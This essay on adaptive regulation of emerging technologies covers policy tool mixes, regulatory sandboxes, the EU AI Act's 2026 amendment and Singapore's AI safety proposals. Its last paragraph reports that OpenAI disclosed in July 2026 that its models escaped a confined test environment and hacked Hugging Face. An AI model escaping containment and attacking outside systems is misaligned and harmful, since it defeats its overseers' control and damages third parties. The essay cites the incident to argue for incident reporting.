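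Politicians may be happy to agree. The Canadian scholars Bruce Doern and Seymour Wilson, whom Howlett and Rayner quote, observed that politicians tend to respond to a problem first by commissioning a study, reorganising a department or making a vague statement. The first two are procedural tools. Other governments start with a hard line, as Italy did with ChatGPT. In *The Politics of Policy Design*, Cairney (2021) describes South Australia's sincere commitment to considering health in all its policies. Advocates of the approach concentrated on better collaboration between departments, but other government decisions undermined the effort. Cairney argues that radical talk about the policy process can become a substitute for radical changes in the tools.

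A deadline would help. If the council's licence expired after two years, the operator could not stay in business without a decision, so it would no longer benefit from delay.

The advice may also be too general to guide a choice. Howlett and colleagues say that regulators already combine licences, standards and fines for ride-hailing companies with consultations and inquiries, and that little is known about how many of these combinations work. A regulator could therefore follow the hybrid recommendation without doing anything new. It would still have to decide which procedural tool to use, how much weight to give it and when to stop consulting and write a rule.

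Research has not yet settled those questions. Virani, Bali and colleagues (2024), in *The design roots of policy problems*, write that it is still uncertain how procedural tools affect a policy's effectiveness, either at the start or later. Maor and Howlett (2023), in *Measuring policy instrument interactions in policy mixes*, write that scholars lack standard terms for how tools interact, which makes it hard to identify the better combinations. Howlett and Ramesh helped write these works, so the doubts come partly from the people who gave the advice.

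The recommendation is more useful as a checklist. An official could go through the table of tools and notice, for example, that a city has plenty of licences but no means of hearing from passengers. Even this takes work. Howlett, Kim and Weaver needed three different methods just to compile a modest inventory of the tools that Canadian governments were using.

### Who does the designing?

All of this assumes that somebody can choose the mix. Cairney describes a gulf between two kinds of research relevant to this assumption. In policy analysis, people learn to define a problem, find feasible solutions, compare them, predict their effects and recommend one to a client. Policy process researchers study what happens in governments, and their work suggests that policymakers usually make small changes, cannot take in all the relevant evidence and share power with many other bodies. Analysts tend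 to find this research impractical, while process researchers think the analysts' steps bear little relation to reality.

The hybrid recommendation belongs mainly to the first tradition. Howlett has tried to join the two, for example through patching, which starts from the policies a government is stuck with. He and Raul Lejano also argue, as Cairney reports, that policies "do not design themselves", so the difficulty of designing them well is no reason to stop trying. Cairney accepts much of this but doubts that knowing more about the policy process will give designers much more control over it. Learning the unwritten rules of a single organisation can take years.

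The invented council's task was unusually easy because it wrote the licence, appointed the panel and changed the conditions by itself. In many countries, a national ministry would set the braking standard, a separate authority would have views about the trip records, and the operator would be negotiating with a dozen other cities. Those cities might want one national rule, so that the same car could work in all of them, or local rules, so that each could respond to complaints from its own passengers. Cairney uses this conflict between national uniformity and local freedom as an example of a choice that designers can clarify but politicians have to make.

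## Adaptive and anticipatory regulation in practice

The invented council could deal with its slow taxis only because it had kept the power to change the licence. Adaptive regulation makes this a general practice. Officials write a rule expecting to review it, and change it as evidence arrives. In anticipatory regulation, officials prepare for a technology's possible effects before those effects appear.

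Estonia has used both anticipatory and adaptive regulation, as *Addressing Policy Challenges of Disruptive Technologies* recounts. In 2006 the government anticipated cyber threats by creating a national computer emergency team and agreeing with firms in critical sectors to share information about them. The following year attackers flooded the computers of ministries, banks and media companies with traffic. The government then adapted, for example by setting up a volunteer unit of programmers to run training exercises. A government could also use only one of these approaches, by banning a product because of a forecast and never reviewing the ban, or by waiting for each new harm and reacting quickly.

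The OECD's *Regulating for the future* makes anticipation part of a wider "adapt-and-learn" process. Officials look for early signs of change, work through several possible futures, and keep revising their rules as they get feedback. The alternative is "regulate-and-forget", in which they solve a problem once and never check the solution. The OECD reports that its members, mostly wealthy countries, still lag in evaluating rules already in effect, the step adaptive regulation most depends on.

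The council's cap on driverless taxis can illustrate how an adaptive rule works:

1. **Provisional limit.** The council allows fifty cars.
2. **Monitoring.** The operator reports every collision and the distance its cars have driven.
3. **Trigger for review.** The council must reconsider the cap after two years, or at once if a car seriously injures someone.
4. **Revision.** The council raises, lowers or keeps the cap, and the process starts again.

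The cap protects people while the council is still learning. Monitoring provides evidence for the review, and the trigger prevents the council from postponing it indefinitely.

The policy brief on Taeihagh and colleagues' article recommends regulatory systems that are "proactive and capable of evolving", which combines anticipatory and adaptive regulation. It also recommends "dynamic adjustment" through "asynchronous regulatory tools" that allow "real-time adaptation". The brief does not explain "asynchronous", but it probably means that different tools should change on different schedules, which seems sensible. For example, a legislature might revise a statute every ten years, a standards body might revise its technical standard every two, and an inspector could change a permit within a day. "Real-time" is harder to take literally, because consultation takes months and firms could not obey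 a rule that changed as often as their software.

### Evidence from Singapore and the United States

Taeihagh, Ramesh and Howlett's closest study of adaptive regulation is in Singapore. In the early 2010s, regulators there watched other countries develop self-driving cars but took no concrete steps, according to the Lee Kuan Yew School (LKYSPP, 2025). That changed with the launch of CETRAN, a centre where companies could test vehicles in real-world conditions within set limits. It was accompanied by Technical Reference 68, a set of voluntary guidelines on testing and safety. The school calls the centre a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial in which firms test a product under limited or relaxed rules. For personal care robots, the government issued provisional standards, listing foreseeable hazards and acknowledging that circumstances may change.

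Voluntary guidelines are easy to revise but also easy to abandon. The OECD gives the example of X, formerly Twitter, which withdrew from the EU's voluntary code on disinformation in May 2023.

Devyani Pande and Taeihagh examined Singapore's approach more systematically in 2023. They described the operational, legal, economic, social and ethical challenges of four kinds of autonomous system (self-driving vehicles, drones, industrial robots and personal care robots) and identified the government's responses. These included mandatory human supervision, a way to stop the machine, a designated person responsible for control, and standards for handling data. According to the summary of the study in *Addressing Policy Challenges of Disruptive Technologies*, Singapore had dealt with most of the challenges and limited the risks while still allowing firms to experiment. It had more to do on ethical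 dilemmas and social effects.

This design amounts to a grid of twenty boxes, which makes gaps easy to find. It is less useful for showing that the measures worked. A government can have a measure for every challenge and still have a high accident rate, so supporting the claim about limiting risks would require accident figures, preferably compared with those from somewhere that regulated differently.

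Firlej and Taeihagh's study of human control compares defence and transport in the United States. Both cases are in the same country, so national politics alone cannot explain why the requirements differ. In defence, people fear that humans will lose control over life-and-death decisions, while in transport many people see removing the human driver as the main benefit. Firlej and Taeihagh distinguish direct from indirect human control and use this distinction to identify where people's roles are changing. For adaptive regulation, this probably means that updating one general rule on human control will not suit every sector. But the study examines what policies require, so it cannot show whether either form of control prevents accidents.

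Singapore's experience proves that adaptive regulation is possible and shows the order in which one government acted, but it is weak evidence about what would happen elsewhere. In a 2021 study quoted by LKYSPP, Tan and Taeihagh attribute the rapid progress on self-driving cars to strong political will, high policy capacity, and cooperation between agencies and with business. A ministry with few specialists has no obvious way to copy that. Singapore may also have an advantage in public confidence. In a 2024 study, Pande and Taeihagh found that Singaporeans who trusted their government to govern autonomous systems were more willing to use them. In OECD data from 30 countries, over a third of people thought their own government was unlikely to regulate new technologies appropriately.

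*Addressing Policy Challenges of Disruptive Technologies* describes a study comparing how two rich states, France and Britain, protect critical infrastructure from cyberattack. France gave a central agency of six hundred people the power to impose minimum standards on private operators, whereas Britain relied more on guidance and financial incentives. The researchers attribute this difference largely to each country's institutional history. Ride-hailing might be a better test of adaptive regulation, because many cities with very different resources had to deal with much the same service.

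### Why a sandbox needs a hard limit

By 2020, regulators in more than fifty jurisdictions had adopted some kind of sandbox for financial technology, according to Koh and Sanguanmoo's *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024). The two economists work out the best possible rule for a regulator who knows much less than the developer, and find that it resembles a sandbox. They do not measure what the existing sandboxes achieved.

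In their model, a technology is either beneficial or harmful. A developer chooses how far to develop it, $l$, and learns privately as it does so. Its belief $\mu$ that the technology is beneficial therefore rises and falls. The regulator does not know what the developer will learn, or how quickly. Development is irreversible. For any given belief, the developer wants at least as much development as the regulator does, perhaps because other people would suffer much of the harm.

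The regulator sets a charge $\phi(l)$ that depends on where the developer stops. It wants the charge that gives the best result under the worst possible learning process:

$$\sup_{\phi}\ \inf_{\mu}\ \mathbb{E}\left[V(\mu_{l^*},\, l^*) + \phi(l^*)\right]$$

Here $V$ is the regulator's payoff before the charge and $l^*$ is the point where the developer chooses to stop. One solution is a fixed entry fee, no further charge up to a quota, and no development beyond it.

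Within the quota, the developer can respond freely to bad news. Because the developer is keener to continue than the regulator, any news bad enough to make the developer stop would make the regulator want to stop too. The quota is meant for what Koh and Sanguanmoo call "weak optimism", in which the developer becomes confident enough to continue but the regulator, with the same belief, would not.

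Made-up numbers for one of their examples illustrate the size of the problem. Suppose the developer gains $l$ if the technology is beneficial and loses $e^l$ if it is harmful, while society gains the same amount but loses ten times as much. If no more news is coming, the developer would stop at $\ln\frac{\mu}{1-\mu}$ and the regulator at $\ln\frac{\mu}{10(1-\mu)}$. If both are 95% sure the technology is beneficial, the developer stops at about 2.9 and the regulator would stop at 0.6. A long period without accidents might raise their confidence to 99%, in which case the developer stops at 4.6 and the regulator would stop at 2.3. Good news raises both stopping points, but the developer still goes too far by the same amount.

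If the regulator is also learning, the best quota changes over time, but only in response to the regulator's own beliefs. A regulator that extends a trial because the firm sounds confident is making a mistake, even if the firm is sincere. Relying only on its own beliefs is hard for a regulator that gets most of its information from the firm. The model also assumes that the regulator can enforce the quota, which is doubtful if the firm has captured the regulator.

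### Rules that do not say what would change them

Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, examined four prominent frameworks for governing AI and found that each has some way to adapt. The US standards institute NIST calls its risk framework a "living document" and promises regular reviews. China labelled its 2023 rules on generative AI "interim". A 2023 US executive order left much to agencies' discretion. The EU's 2024 AI Act, which regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose, is hard to amend, but officials can change some key provisions without a new law.

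None of the four specifies what kind of information would lead to a change. For example, it is unclear what the EU would have to learn before adding a use of AI to the Act's list of high-risk uses or removing one. The executive order also shows that a rule that is easy to improve may be easy to abolish. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025 and needed no evidence about AI to do so.

Kolt and colleagues think open-ended standards may be better on balance than specific triggers, as long as regulators keep gathering information. Nobody can list every contingency in advance, and a detailed list could stop a regulator from responding to something that is not on it. Kolt and colleagues admit that regulators would still find it hard to decide how to interpret the information they gather and whether to act on it.

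Their reply is more convincing about what the council decides than about when it decides. The council does not need to say in advance what it will do about a serious injury, but it can commit to holding a review within a month and publishing its reasons. It would keep its discretion but find it harder to ignore the evidence.

### When waiting to learn is dangerous

Under adaptive regulation, regulators learn partly from failures, so it works best when the early ones are small. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026), a George Washington University paper, still recommends it as the default for emerging technologies, because information is scarce at first and the technologies keep changing. But where a technology could cause extreme harm, the paper recommends that regulators first specify the extreme outcomes, then use scenarios to think them through in advance.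 It also warns that firms may get around a rule or fight it, so governments should prepare to cope with harm as well as prevent it.

Kolt and colleagues explain that delay can be very harmful because the burden of early precautions often grows steadily, whereas harm that spreads through connected systems can multiply. For example, if a precaution imposes the same burden every month, six months of it impose six times the burden of one, while harm that doubles monthly becomes 64 times as large during a six-month delay. They compare this to a pandemic, in which closing borders does the most good early, when officials know least.

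Monitoring can also make a technology seem safer than it is. Suppose a product causes a disaster once in every thousand uses. In a sandbox that allows a hundred uses, there would be about a 90% chance of no disaster, and everyone involved would then be more confident in the product. Koh and Sanguanmoo similarly argue that when a technology's harms are rare and extreme, the absence of disasters increases the optimism that their quota is meant to contain.

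Critics usually object that acting early sacrifices the benefits of new technology to prevent harms that may never happen. Kolt and colleagues partly accept this, and would look at how closely an AI system is connected to other systems, since a fault in an isolated one probably does less damage. This seems like the right question. It suggests that regulators can start with loose limits where failures stay local, and tighten them if necessary. If one failure could spread faster than they can respond, they should start with tight limits and relax them only when they have positive evidence of safety. It is hard to tell which situation they are in, because scenarios can help officials imagine a disaster but do not show how likely it is.

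### Legal certainty and the EU AI Act

Firms have their own complaint about adaptive rules, which is that a product designed for this year's rule may break next year's. A government can reduce the cost by announcing when rules will change and by exempting products already on the market. The EU did both in July 2026, when it amended the AI Act through a law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The main changes to the timetable were:

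| Rule | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems that stand alone, such as those for recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Marking AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| At least one AI sandbox in each member state | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
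| Ban on AI systems for making sexual images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

The delay for high-risk systems was partly due to missing technical standards. Under the Act, a system that meets an official European standard counts as meeting the corresponding legal requirement. The European Commission asked two standards bodies for these standards in May 2023, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timetable last updated in October 2026. The bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and are still developing the rest.

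The Commission had proposed something much closer to an adaptive rule. Under its proposal, described in Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the high-risk rules would have started to apply six or twelve months after the Commission confirmed that standards and other compliance tools were available. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, rejected this trigger in favour of fixed dates.

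Fixed dates tell firms when the rules will apply, but the standards may not be ready by then. Under the Commission's proposal, firms would have had standards to work from but less notice of the date. That proposal also set a final deadline of 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, according to Leaseurope, the European leasing industry's federation. The legislators chose the same day as their fixed date, so they gave up any chance of an earlier start for these systems without gaining extra time if the standards are late again.

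The exemption for existing products protects firms that planned around the old rules, but it may also discourage them from improving old designs. Cuatrecasas notes that if a firm has lawfully sold at least one unit of a high-risk system before the rules apply, it can keep selling that model without new obligations until it changes the design significantly. It must then comply in full.

The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act regulates too much and demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the amendment mostly delayed the requirements when the EU should have changed them. Someone who thinks the requirements are about right could still accept part of this criticism. The EU postponed the high-risk rules because of evidence that it wasn't ready to apply them, and that evidence is little help in judging whether the rules suit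 the technology.

The new ban, aimed at "nudifier" apps, is a better example of adaptation. It was not in the Commission's proposal of November 2025, but the Council and Parliament added it in March 2026, with a start date of 2 December 2026. It adds a ninth practice to the list of prohibited practices in the European Commission's *AI Act*. This was fast compared with the EU's data protection law, which spent four years in negotiation after the first full draft. However, the harm was easy to recognise and few politicians would want to defend it, so the speed is weak evidence of how the EU would handle a risk that experts still disagree about.

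### Singapore's proposals in 2026

Singapore has recently presented its approach at international meetings. Lee (2026) reports in *AI may need aviation-style safety regulations to gain trust* that on 17 September 2026 Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development, suggested that AI may eventually need a safety regime like civil aviation's. Teo pointed out that thousands of standards and regulations keep air passengers safe, and said that Singapore would build safeguards for AI while adopting it. AI is still far from having such a regime, given that Europe's standards bodies needed more than three years to publish their first standard under the AI Act.

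Nine days later the foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the United Nations that governments should explore a "UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards". Garekar (2026) reports in *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* that such a treaty could set out principles and create institutions, as the UN's climate convention did. Balakrishnan also called for rigorous testing before deployment, clear limits on what autonomous systems can do and ways to intervene when they misbehave. These proposals fit the brief's advice to be proactive and work across borders. But Balakrishnan considered it too late to halt development, because of superpower rivalry and the money at stake. This is a version of Collingridge's worry about entrenchment, and means that the governments proposing adaptive rules have already ruled out the strictest option.

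Prime Minister Lawrence Wong made the most practical proposal at a virtual leaders' meeting on 28 October. AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026) describes a trial in which countries would agree on categories of AI incident and securely share information about them. They would find out what works before considering a wider framework. The trial would include near misses, which may not trigger existing reporting requirements. Wong also noted that most of what governments know about the leading models' safety comes from their developers.

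Both the pilot and the system it helps design would be adaptive, and the pilot would supply the monitoring that many rules lack. Many incidents worth reporting have already occurred. Lee recounts, for example, that in July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its models had escaped a confined test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share code. Aviation regulators can learn from crashes partly because a crash does not spread to other aircraft, whereas a failure in a widely used AI model might spread. The proposal covers collecting and sharing information but does not specify what a government would have to do when it received a report like OpenAI's.
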